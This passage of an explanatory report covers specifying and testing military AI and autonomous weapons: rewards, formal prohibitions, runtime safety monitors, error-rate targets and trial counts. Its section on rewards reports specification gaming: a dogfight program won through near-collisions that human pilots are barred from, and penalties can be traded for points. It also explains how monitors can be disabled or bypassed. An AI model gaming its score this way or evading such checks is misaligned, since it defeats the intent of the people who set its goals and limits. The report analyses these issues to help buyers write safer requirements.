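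The gap between 90% and 25% would be especially dangerous in a decision-support system, because an officer may use the confidence figure to decide when to check the program's output. A buyer could write a requirement for the figure: "Of the targets that the program labels with 90% confidence, at least 85% shall be correct, at every viewing angle in the operating envelope." The developer would also have to list the angles, seasons and backgrounds in the training data, so the buyer could compare them with the conditions in which the army expects to fight.

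#### Rewards

Developers train some systems with a reward, a score that goes up when the software does well and down when it does badly. The software tries many actions and learns which ones raise the score. If the score leaves out something that people care about, the software may learn to ignore it.

In 2020, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The contest was part of a programme to build trust in autonomous air combat, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), an account by one of the competing teams. DARPA started with dogfights because human pilots must master the basic manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions. Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that a program by Heron Systems won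 the contest and then beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0.

Heron's program dominated the other programs by flying straight at them while firing, sometimes turning away within 100 feet of a collision. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the US Air Force and Navy normally require pilots in training to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid head-on attacks. The distance prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

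The program won, so it did what the contest measured, but whether it missed the intent depends on what the buyer wanted. Commanders might accept near-collisions from a cheap aircraft with no pilot, and the guidebook warns against copying human methods out of habit. But an air force that wants pilots to trust a robotic wingman would probably want it to keep its distance. A buyer who cares about that distance has to include it in the requirements.

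Developers can add such things to the reward, but a reward is different from a requirement. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers made the penalty for leaving the permitted area large enough that an aircraft that shot down two opponents and then crossed the boundary would end up with a negative score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software earns 1 point for each opponent it shoots down and loses 3 for crossing the boundary. Shooting down two opponents and crossing gives −1, which the software learns to treat as a bad result. Shooting down four and crossing gives +1, which is better than staying inside and shooting down nobody. The requirement "the aircraft shall not leave the area" allows no such trade, but if a developer puts the rule into the reward as a penalty, enough points can outweigh it. Testers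 therefore need to check the rule separately, and a buyer may want another part of the system to enforce it as a prohibition.

Officials approve the requirements, but a contractor's engineers usually choose the scores used in the reward. Seraphin and Miles interviewed 12 specialists in AI and defence for *Toward a Balanced Approach* and concluded that policymakers should help to develop the measures these systems optimise. They warn that the systems may otherwise behave in ways nobody intended. A contract could require the developer to show the buyer the reward and explain in plain language each trade-off, such as how many enemy aircraft are worth one crossing of the boundary.

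Decision-support software can also do well on a convenient measure. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which reposts a Breaking Defense report, adds that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If a contract required only ten plans in ten seconds, the tools would pass. The buyer also has to define a workable plan, for example one in which every aircraft has enough fuel and carries a weapon that can destroy its target. Software can check those two conditions, but it is much harder to specify that a plan should be wise.

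### Assumptions as part of the requirement

Recent research on requirements for machine learning tries to bring hidden assumptions into the open. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from an established formula:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the surroundings, S for the specification of the machine and R for what people want. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, people will get what they want. For a car that brakes automatically, R might be that it doesn't hit pedestrians, S that it detects them and brakes, and D that the pedestrians are visible. With machine learning, S is partly missing because the car learned its behaviour from data. D is often unstated, because it depends on what the data happened to include.

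Bennaceur and colleagues tested a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and ordinary braking software. A program generated scenarios by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some of them, including cases with small children, people crossing from left to right and bad weather.

The developers can respond to each failure by changing one of the three parts of the formula. They can improve the car, for example by training it on more pictures of children. They can revise the requirement. Or they can narrow the assumptions, for example by stating that the car isn't meant for extreme fog.

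In a weapons programme, narrowing the operating envelope would be tempting because it is cheap. If a drone can't recognise ambulances in snow, the contractor can propose removing snow from the envelope, and the drone then passes without being any better. This is reasonable only if commanders will keep the drone out of the snow. A buyer could insist that the commanders who will use the weapon agree to any narrowing of the envelope.

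Another approach is to specify how wrong a learned component may be, without specifying how it works. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls this a perception contract. For each true state of the world, the contract gives a set containing every output the component might produce. For instance, when a car is 50 centimetres from the centre of its lane, the camera software might report anything from 40 to 60 centimetres. Engineers can then try to prove that the steering keeps the car in its lane for every value in that range. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

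A perception contract may cover only some environments, and one built from data is only as reliable as that data. It also works better for measuring quantities such as distance than for judging whether a soldier is surrendering. An error of ten centimetres may be harmless to a steering system, but a system that mistakes surrender for attack cannot be only slightly wrong.

### Better sentences

Middleton recommends templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks to fill in. One might be "When [event], the [system] shall [action] within [time]." Someone rewriting "The drone shall respond appropriately to surrender" to fit this template would have to name an event, an action and a time. A template can help writers notice a missing part, but they still have to judge whether a time limit of, say, two seconds is right.

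Some tools, such as NASA's Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool (FRET), also translate the written requirement into logic that software can analyse. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET to handle probabilities. A requirement in FRET can specify the mode of operation, the condition, the component, the probability, the timing and the response. One aviation company's requirement reads roughly: in automatic take-off mode, whenever something is on the runway, the sensor system shall detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99.

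The position of the probability in the sentence matters a great deal. Compare two versions of a rule for a weapon:

1. In at least 99% of missions, the weapon shall withhold fire whenever an ambulance comes into view.
2. Whenever an ambulance comes into view, the weapon shall withhold fire with a probability of at least 99%.

Suppose ambulances appear in one mission out of 200. A weapon that fires at every ambulance it detects meets the first version of the requirement, because 99.5% of missions have no ambulances, but it fails the second. Mavridou and colleagues deliberately placed the probability so that the requirement has the second meaning.

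The researchers collected 334 requirements to test the extended tool. It could express most of them, including all 21 from the aviation company, but not some that involved a time window such as "between 0.5 and 2 seconds from now". The researchers and the company spent about 30 hours checking that the logic for the 21 requirements matched what the company meant, even though the company's representative was already an expert in formal logic. One of the English versions requires a probability greater than "0.99%", while the formal version has 0.9999. A detector that misses 98 out of 100 intrusions on the runway would meet the English version if it were read literally.

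Language models can help translate ordinary English into logic. Mavridou and colleagues cite research in which models translated correctly 18–43% more often when they used a structured form as an intermediate step. They still consider tools such as FRET essential for safety-critical systems, because language models can make things up.

Suitable analysis software could catch the conflict between the two speed rules in Middleton's formation example, because the conflict is arithmetical. It would not flag halting under artillery fire as a bad idea. Logic also cannot determine what counts as an ambulance. In a formula, "ambulance in view" is only a label that is either true or false, and someone still has to decide whether it applies to a muddy van with wounded soldiers inside.

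### Scenarios, envelopes and human crews

A buyer can also specify behaviour through examples, by including in the contract a set of scenarios and the acceptable responses to each. This suits judgements that are easier to recognise than to define, such as how close to drive to a group of refugees. By the guidebook's estimate, an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, so any set will be a tiny sample. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that their search finds every failure, since it explores only the factors that people thought to include. Developers may also tune the system to the scenarios they have seen. The buyer can keep some scenarios back for the final tests, provided the contract describes the general range they come from.

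A stated operating envelope limits what the scenarios have to cover, but forces often use equipment in ways its designers didn't plan. The guidebook mentions the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews worked out new techniques to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon outside its envelope may have nobody to work out new techniques, and it may not even detect that conditions have changed. In the aviation company's system, the learned components can have detectors that raise a flag when sensor data look unlike the training data. A buyer could require such a flag, but the detector can also make mistakes and needs its own requirement.

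Requirements can spell out less if they compare the system with people. The guidebook suggests using the standards that human operators already have to meet. In the formation example, the army could send ten trained crews over an unfamiliar route with surprises along the way, and require the autonomous vehicle to protect the force at least as well as the median crew. Nobody would have to predict the right response to each surprise, because the crews would supply a range of reasonable ones.

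According to the guidebook, suitable human standards may not exist, and some depend on an expert's opinion. Tests designed for people also leave out abilities that almost everyone has. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a shadow from a hole, but a machine might pass the same test without that ability. A machine can also match the average human score while making different mistakes. For example, a vehicle might do better than human crews on open ground but drive into one in three ditches.

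The guidebook also describes task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks and add more as evidence accumulates, much as soldiers qualify for one job at a time. This lets a buyer start with tasks that are easier to specify. A vehicle might first be approved to keep formation on open ground in daylight, and need separate approval for night driving or for towns. Commanders would have to resist using it in towns before that approval.

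## Can a requirement state what a system must never do?

A negative requirement states something a system must never do. Listing a few of these may be easier than describing the right behaviour for every situation, which nobody can do. For example, a buyer can require that a drone not cross a border, even without being able to specify how it should search for enemy lorries.

Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, want US defence programmes to write formal requirements for what a system must never do. They argue that programmes concentrate on what a system must do and often leave the prohibitions implicit. Their thesis, written at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, concerns unmanned undersea vehicles. Satellite links don't work at depth, and acoustic messages carry little data and often fail,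 so an operator may be unable to stop a vehicle that misbehaves.

### From a hazard to a prohibition

Their proposal has four steps. The example here is a vehicle that might damage a seabed cable, and the distance is invented.

1. Derive the prohibition. The team draws on hazard analysis, legal review, the rules of engagement and an ethical assessment. The danger to cables might lead to "The vehicle shall not come within 200 metres of a listed cable."
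2. Trace it. The team records which hazard or law the prohibition comes from, which part of the design enforces it and which tests check it. An engineer who later wants to reduce the 200 metres can then find out why someone chose them.
3. Enforce it. A separate software component, which Fasano and Silva call a sidecar, checks the mission software's decisions and blocks any that would break a prohibition.
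4. Recheck it. Whenever developers retrain or change the mission software, testers check it against the same prohibitions.

Fasano and Silva would prefer a different contractor to build the sidecar, because a company that earns its money from mission performance has a reason to loosen the limits. But they don't require the sidecar to run on separate hardware. If it shares a computer and a depth sensor with the mission software, one fault could disable both the sidecar and the mission software, so a buyer could require the sidecar to have its own computer and sensor.

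Fasano and Silva worked from unclassified documents and applied their method to an imaginary surveillance vehicle. They acknowledge that they have not tested the method empirically, so we don't know whether it would prevent more accidents than existing safety work or how much it would cost.

Fasano and Silva cite *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), a study for the US Navy, in support of firm limits on behaviour. Berzins found that there was still no effective way to reduce several of the hazards that AI brings to weapons. One is the adversarial example, such as an enemy's paint pattern that fools a classifier. In 2021, no published defence solved this problem. However, a limit that relies on a classifier is open to the same attack.

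### Why tests can't prove "never"

Consider this prohibition for an armed drone: "The drone shall never release a weapon unless an operator's authorisation is valid and the aim point lies inside the permitted area." Engineers can write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

□(release → (authorised ∧ inside))

The square means "at all times", the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". At any moment, each of the three words is either true or false. The drone breaks the rule only if it releases a weapon while "authorised" or "inside" is false.

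One violation in a test shows that the drone fails this requirement, but no number of clean tests can show that it passes, because "never" covers every situation the drone could face. Testers might fly 10,000 simulated missions without a violation and still miss the case in which an authorisation expires a tenth of a second before release. Statistical testing can only estimate an upper limit on how often violations are likely to happen.

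Fasano and Silva define negative requirements as applying "under any conditions", but their tests would show only that the prohibited behaviour does not occur "under defined conditions". To get closer to "never", engineers have to design the drone so that it can't release a weapon without passing both checks.

Writing the formula also helps people notice what it leaves out. Suppose the missile flies for 40 seconds and the operator withdraws the authorisation after 10. The drone still satisfies the formula, because the authorisation was valid at release. If the missile can abort its attack, the buyer needs another requirement, such as "If the operator withdraws authorisation at least five seconds before impact, the missile shall turn away from the target."

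The aim point could also be one metre inside the boundary, in which case the blast would reach well outside it. If the drone's estimate of the aim point can be wrong by 30 metres and the warhead is dangerous out to 100 metres, the boundary in the software should be at least 130 metres inside the real one.

### How a monitor enforces a limit

Runtime assurance uses a separate, simpler monitor to override the main software when it is about to break a set limit. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. Deterministic means the same inputs always produce the same response.

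Blocking a weapon release is fairly simple because the monitor only has to withhold a signal, but keeping a moving aircraft inside an area is harder because the aircraft can't stop at the boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. The monitor therefore has to act while the system can still avoid breaking the limit.

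It works in four steps:

1. Monitor: it reads the system's position, speed and other measurements, along with the command that the main software wants to give.
2. Trigger: it calculates whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the system within its limits. When the remaining margin gets too small, it intervenes.
3. Fallback: it replaces or adjusts the command so that the system carries out the backup manoeuvre.
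4. Return of control: once the main software's commands are safe again, the monitor lets them through.

A safety system can also take over from a person instead of from the main software. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

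In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more gradual monitor on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research on autonomy. In 14 tests in September 2024, the monitor had to enforce limits on g-force, altitude and position, sometimes in combination, while the pilot tried to break them. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

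The monitor repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began the turn immediately. It calculated the smallest margin, h, that the aircraft would have before reaching a limit. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh), for h of zero or more

The number β determines how early the monitor starts to intervene. Suppose h is in seconds and β is 0.5, an invented value. With a margin of ten seconds, λ is less than 0.01 and the pilot has almost full control. At two seconds, λ is about 0.37, so the backup command makes up over a third of the mixture. At zero, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. As the aircraft turns away and the margin grows, λ falls and the pilot gradually regains control.

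Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The g-force test was less clear. The measured force went beyond the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, partly because the aircraft took time to respond to commands. A tester would have had to fail the aircraft under a contract that said "shall never exceed 4 g". A buyer whose true limit is 4 g could have the monitor enforce 3.5 g.

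Under the designers' simplified model, this overshoot couldn't happen. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee based on a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. A requirement for a monitor should therefore specify how much wind, delay and sensor error the monitor must tolerate.

The method should also work when AI software supplies the commands, but a human pilot supplied them in these flights. The tests also didn't involve releasing weapons.

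*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an aircraft flown by a neural network, with a runtime monitor and a second monitor that can switch control to a safety pilot, who can also choose to take over. The crew can turn the runtime monitor off or change its settings. This is sensible on a test flight, but a monitor has no effect while it is off, so a buyer of an operational weapon should specify who may make these changes and require the system to record each one.

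### What mathematics can prove about the monitor

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a design has a stated property. One method, model checking, uses software to examine every state that a model of the system can reach. If a monitor's output depends on 20 signals that are each on or off, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can easily check them all. The check could prove that no combination makes the monitor permit a release unless "authorised" and "inside" are both true.

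This is a real proof of "never", but it applies only to the monitor's design. It depends on several assumptions that engineers have to check in other ways:

- The inputs are true. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals, the drone may calculate that its target is inside the permitted area when it is five kilometres outside.
- The permitted area is right. The proof would be just as valid if an officer had drawn the area around the wrong village.
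- The weapon has no other way to release. A wiring fault or another program with access to the launcher could bypass the monitor.
- The finished code and hardware match the design.

The Department of Defense guidebook notes that formal verification is expensive, becomes difficult for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. These limits are a good reason to keep the monitor small. The guidebook also says that defining a safety boundary that depends on many quantities at once, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge. An aircraft's safe distance from a border, for example, depends on its speed, direction, altitude and load.

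Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the main software changes, because the monitor should work with any main software. This can be consistent with Fasano and Silva's rule that testers must recheck the prohibitions after every update. For example, a change to the way a drone plans its route doesn't affect the proof about the monitor, but testers still need to check that the update hasn't changed the signals the monitor receives or made the drone depend on the monitor every few minutes. If the update retrains a classifier whose output the monitor uses, they need to test the prohibition thoroughly again.

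### Prohibitions that need interpretation

A monitor can compare a position with a boundary, but it has to rely on other software to interpret what the sensors detect when the requirement depends on whether a person is surrendering, because it can't measure that.

| The drone shall not... | What the monitor checks | How the check can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| leave the permitted area | Position | False or jammed navigation signals |
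| attack after 18:00 | A clock | The clock is wrong |
| attack without authorisation | A coded message | An enemy has stolen the code |
| attack a marked ambulance | A classifier's label | Mud hides the emblem |
| attack a person who surrenders | A classifier's label | The software misreads the person's posture or intentions |

The checks on position, time and messages can fail too, but engineers can often measure the error and add a margin. It is not clear what margin they could add to a check for whether someone is surrendering.

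Suppose a classifier recognises 95 out of 100 people who are surrendering, and the monitor blocks every attack on anyone it labels as surrendering. Even if engineers have proved that the monitor works perfectly, it still permits attacks on the other five. The drone can therefore comply with a requirement never to attack people who are surrendering only as often as the classifier recognises them.

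A second classifier would help if it made different mistakes. If it also missed 5% of surrenders, independently of the first, both would miss only about one in 400. But darkness or smoke may cause both to fail at the same time. If the monitor uses the same classifier as the mission software, it adds no protection against that classifier's mistakes.

Fasano and Silva propose that the sidecar enforce rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as executable logic. This is plausible for a rule such as "do not enter this area before noon". A rule about surrender is harder to enforce than to write as logic, because the sidecar would have to reliably determine what a person is doing. Fasano and Silva don't explain how it would do that.

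A buyer can sometimes replace a prohibition that needs interpretation with a stricter one that doesn't. For instance, the buyer might allow the drone to attack only objects more than four metres long. This would protect soldiers who surrender on foot, as long as the drone can measure size reliably and no vehicle is close to them. It would not protect a tank crew who surrender inside their tank, and it would stop the drone from attacking enemy soldiers on foot. The buyer could also require an operator to approve each attack where people might surrender, but the operator would need a clear enough picture to recognise a surrender.

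### Doing nothing is not enough

A drone can meet a requirement never to attack the wrong target by never operating. The formula for weapon release has the same weakness. It is true whenever "release" is false, so a contractor could meet it by building a drone that can't fire.

Each prohibition on an action therefore needs a positive requirement to go with it. Here are two examples with invented numbers:

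- In trials, the drone shall attack at least 90% of authorised targets inside the permitted area.
- The monitor shall intervene in no more than 1 in 100 missions in which the drone would have stayed within its limits anyway.

Testers could check the second requirement in simulation by running each mission with the monitor on and then with it off.

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work on runtime assurance for autonomous driving has concentrated on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions. The framework also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to complete its mission, which means reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted regions and staying within its remaining budget. A similar check could stop a drone from taking a detour that avoids every forbidden area but uses up the fuel it needs to get home.

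Doing nothing can also break a prohibition. A drone that must not fly below 500 metres will break that limit if it switches off its engine. Prohibitions can conflict too. A drone may be able to avoid hitting another aircraft only by crossing a border it must not cross, so the contract should specify which limit has priority.

In a decision-support system, the monitor might remove recommended targets within 300 metres of a listed hospital. If a target is left out without explanation, an officer may assume the system missed it and add it by hand. The system should therefore show which targets it has blocked and why.

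### A safe fallback can become dangerous

If an undersea vehicle loses track of its position in peacetime, a sensible fallback is to surface, send its location and wait for a ship to collect it. In a war, this could reveal the operation and let the enemy capture the vehicle. Similarly, a level turn is a reasonable fallback for an aircraft on a test range, but near an enemy missile battery it could make the aircraft easier to hit.

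Berzins points out that almost all earlier work on risk analysis assumed that the probability of an unwanted event stays the same over time, although the probability of hostile action is very different in peace and war. An assessment that found surfacing to be the safest fallback in peacetime would need to be repeated for combat.

Some designers make the operator the fallback, but Berzins found that a major cause of accidents with automatic controls in aircraft and cars was that people didn't understand the situation when the system suddenly handed control back to them. Operators also get less practice at manual control when the automation usually works. Berzins recommends early warnings of unusual conditions and regular practice in emergency recovery. One possible requirement is "The system shall warn the operator at least 20 seconds before it hands over control." The system can meet this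 only if it detects the problem that early, so the buyer also needs to specify a fallback for sudden failures.

A buyer could require several fallbacks and let the commander choose one before each mission. For the undersea vehicle, the choices might be to surface, rest on the seabed or return the way it came. Engineers would have to verify each one, and the commander could still choose badly.

An enemy may also learn what triggers the fallback. If jamming makes every drone return to base, the enemy can stop an attack by twenty drones without shooting any of them down. Testers should therefore try to trigger the fallback, and commanders should know how easily they succeeded.

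## What error rate should be allowed, and how many tests would show it is met?

Tests can't prove that a drone will never attack an ambulance, but they can show that such attacks are rare. The buyer first has to decide how rare they must be. A requirement to be right "at least 99% of the time" may be much too lenient for a drone that passes hundreds of civilian vehicles and needlessly strict for one that patrols an empty sea.

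### From tolerable harm to an error rate

Officials can start from the amount of harm they are prepared to tolerate. They divide it by the number of chances the system has to make the mistake and by the harm each mistake would do:

p = H / (N × S)

H is the tolerable harm per mission, N is the expected number of encounters per mission, S is the average harm from one mistake, and p is the highest tolerable error rate per encounter.

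Here is an example with invented numbers. Officials decide that a drone that hunts enemy lorries may cause, on average, no more than one civilian death in 1,000 missions, so H is 0.001. The drone passes five civilian vehicles on a typical mission, and an attack on one of them would kill two people. The tolerable error rate is therefore 0.001 / (5 × 2), or one in 10,000 encounters. If the contract required the drone to be right in only 99% of encounters, the army should expect one civilian death every ten missions on average.

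The tolerable error rate depends heavily on where the drone flies. Over a town where it passes 50 civilian vehicles, the rate falls to one in 100,000. A buyer who can't get a classifier that good could keep the drone out of towns or fit a smaller warhead. An operator who stops half of the wrong attacks would double the tolerable rate, but the buyer can rely on this only if someone has measured how many the operator stops.

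Engineers can't supply H, the tolerable number of deaths. The risk matrix in the US safety standard ranks hazards but doesn't set this number, so a named official has to choose it. H is an average, and one death per 1,000 missions gives the same average as one attack that kills 50 people in 50,000 missions. Officials may therefore want a separate limit on deaths in any single event.

### Other ways to choose the number

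If officials refuse to write down a tolerable number of deaths, they could instead require the drone to make no more mistakes than a trained crew would. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an ethics paper from Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, argues that testers should compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including a human.

If the drone's allowed error rate is based on that of human crews, the buyer has to measure the crews too. If they attack two civilian vehicles in 1,000 simulated encounters, their true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.02% and 0.7%, so the drone's target would be uncertain by a factor of about 30. A human standard can also be too low. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and few air forces would accept new software just because it was no worse than those crews.

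Another approach, from British safety practice, is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Designers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. A second camera that halves the error rate for 1% of the drone's price would clearly have to be added. This rule pushes designers to do better than a fixed limit requires, but a tester can't use it to pass or fail a drone. A buyer could set a fixed limit and also require the contractor to list the safety measures it rejected, with their costs.

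### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to conduct operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's predictions or classifications that are correct. This percentage can be very misleading when targets are rare.

Suppose a system looks at 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It flags 95% of the targets and 1% of everything else. That is about 9.5 targets and 9.9 other objects, so about half of the objects it flags are not targets. Its accuracy is just under 99%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 990 objects, for an accuracy of 99%.

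The share of wrong nominations depends on how common targets are, even though the software stays the same:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |

The Department of Defense manual calls for test strategies to include precision and recall as well as accuracy. Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 49%. A contractor can inflate precision by testing on equal numbers of targets and other objects, which would give 99% for this system. The requirement therefore has to state what proportion of the test objects are targets. If one object in 100 is a target, the system could flag only about 0.1% of the other objects for nine in ten flagged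 objects to be real targets.

A low false-alarm rate can still include a dangerous pattern of errors. If five of the 990 other objects are ambulances, a system could flag all five, along with four rocks, and still have a false-alarm rate below 1%. Ambulances need their own limit, based on the harm an attack on them would do.

The buyer also has to define an encounter. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will take 200 pictures of an ambulance in 20 seconds, and the drone could misidentify the ambulance in any of them. If the error rate is one in 10,000 per picture and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 2%. If the limit is one error in 10,000 encounters, a contractor who reports errors per picture could appear to meet it even though the drone's error rate per encounter is about 200 times the limit.

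A better requirement, again with invented numbers, would have several parts:

1. The system shall nominate at least 95% of the targets it encounters.
2. Where one object in 100 is a target, at least 90% of its nominations shall be targets.
3. The system shall nominate protected vehicles in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, where an encounter lasts from the moment a vehicle comes into view until it leaves.
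4. The system shall meet each limit separately by day, at night and in rain.
5. The buyer shall accept each result only if the tests support it with 95% confidence.

The same list would suit a decision-support system, where the second line matters especially because it determines how much checking the officer has to do. With the original system, an officer would get about 19 nominations and have to find the ten or so that were wrong.

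### How many trials without a failure?

If a drone's true error rate is p, its chance of getting through one trial without a mistake is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want enough trials that a drone at the limit would probably make at least one mistake. For a confidence level C, the number of trials without failure must be:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

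Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes that a test range can stage 20 encounters a day.

| Highest allowed error rate | Trials without failure | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 410 years |

The number of error-free tests needed is about three divided by the allowed error rate. The 95% confidence level means that a drone with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

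A short series of tests can establish little. Singletary and colleagues reported that the X-62's safety monitor succeeded on all 14 flights. If those flights had been random, independent samples of ordinary use, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 19%. They weren't random, because the pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits, so they are better evidence about hard cases than that figure implies. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. To show beforehand that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 encounters without an error.

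A rule that allows no failures can reject systems that meet the limit. A drone with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has a 74% chance. Testers could allow one failure and still have the same confidence that the 1% limit is met if they ran 473 trials.

The contract has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Otherwise, the contractor may blame each failure on bad luck and ask to start again. A drone with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

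### What war does to the arithmetic

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which the army will use the system. Both assumptions can fail on a test range. If testers drive the same ten ambulances past the drone 30 times each, they have 300 results but may have learned about only ten vehicles. Ten trials without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 26%, not below 1%.

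The second assumption is much weaker in war. The enemy chooses where to fight, paints vehicles, jams radios and looks for whatever confuses the software. Civilians flee in vehicles that the tests did not include. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that test results are harder to generalise for AI-enabled weapons than for conventional ones, because AI-enabled weapons do complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings and their failures are harder to foresee. It suggests that buyers may have to accept some risk of failure and concentrate on making systems fail without causing harm.

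A buyer should read "fewer than one error in 10,000" as applying only to conditions like those of the test, so the figure is incomplete without the operating envelope. For example, a drone tested only in summer has no proven error rate in snow.

The trials also have to be new to the software. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes between test data that developers and testers share and an independent set that developers never see. The independent set must have nothing in common with the training data and must include unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs. Even so, it becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers learn the score after each attempt and adjust the software, they gradually fit it to data they haven't seen. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which partly addresses this problem.

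Testers need to know what the developers trained on so that they can choose different cases. Under the manual, testers work with the programme manager to write access to the training data, the model and the training methods into the contract. A buyer who leaves out this access may later have to pay for it or test without it.

### Spending scarce tests where the risk is greatest

The manual bases the amount of testing a system needs on assessments of risk to the mission. It does not prescribe an error rate or a number of trials for every system.

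Suppose testers can run 1,000 live encounters across ten combinations of weather, light and terrain. An equal split gives 100 trials each, enough to show an error rate below about 3% in each condition if no errors occur. But testers might conclude from hazard analysis that the drone is most likely to attack an ambulance at dusk in a town. With 460 error-free trials in that condition and 60 in each of the other nine, they could show an error rate below about 0.7% there and below about 5% in each of the others.

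To estimate the drone's error rate, testers have to weight each result by how often its condition will occur on missions. If dusk in a town accounts for 46% of the trials but 2% of the missions, adding up the failures won't give the right rate.

Several techniques help to find failures with fewer trials:

- Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each have over a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. They may miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once.
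- Boundary search looks for the point at which performance breaks down. A simulator might show that the drone recognises a red cross in rain at 1,200 metres but not at 1,300. Live flights on either side of that distance would teach testers more than another flight in sunshine.
- Adversarial testing puts a team in the enemy's place. The manual requires live-fire testing to include attempts to deceive the AI and attacks that corrupt its data.

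Testers use these techniques to look for failures deliberately, so the formula doesn't apply to the results. If a team fools a classifier with 30 out of 100 paint patterns, that doesn't mean the classifier has a 30% error rate in ordinary use. But an enemy who finds one of those patterns can use it at will.

### What simulation can add

Live trials are slow, and space for them is limited. DOT&E, the US Department of Defense's operational test office, has called for more open-air range space, including for unmanned systems. Simulation can produce millions of encounters, some of them too dangerous to stage live.

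The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends combining three kinds of testing. Live tests use real equipment in real places. Virtual tests put people or equipment into a simulated environment, and constructive tests replace the equipment with a model too. A programme can begin with mostly constructive tests and add real components as the system matures. The guidebook warns that the simulated parts are hard to make realistic.

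A million clean runs show that the error rate is low in the simulator. To apply that result to the battlefield, testers have to check the simulator, for example by staging the same encounters live and in simulation. If the live and simulated results match in all of 299 comparisons, testers can be 95% confident that they differ less than 1% of the time. Those comparisons can't support a claim about errors that happen once in a million encounters, because the simulator might be wrong in those cases.

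*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* favours data from actual conditions when using a weapon is especially risky. Simulation is still useful for finding failures, since testers can try to reproduce each one live, but it is weaker evidence that there are none.

### Building a case from several kinds of evidence

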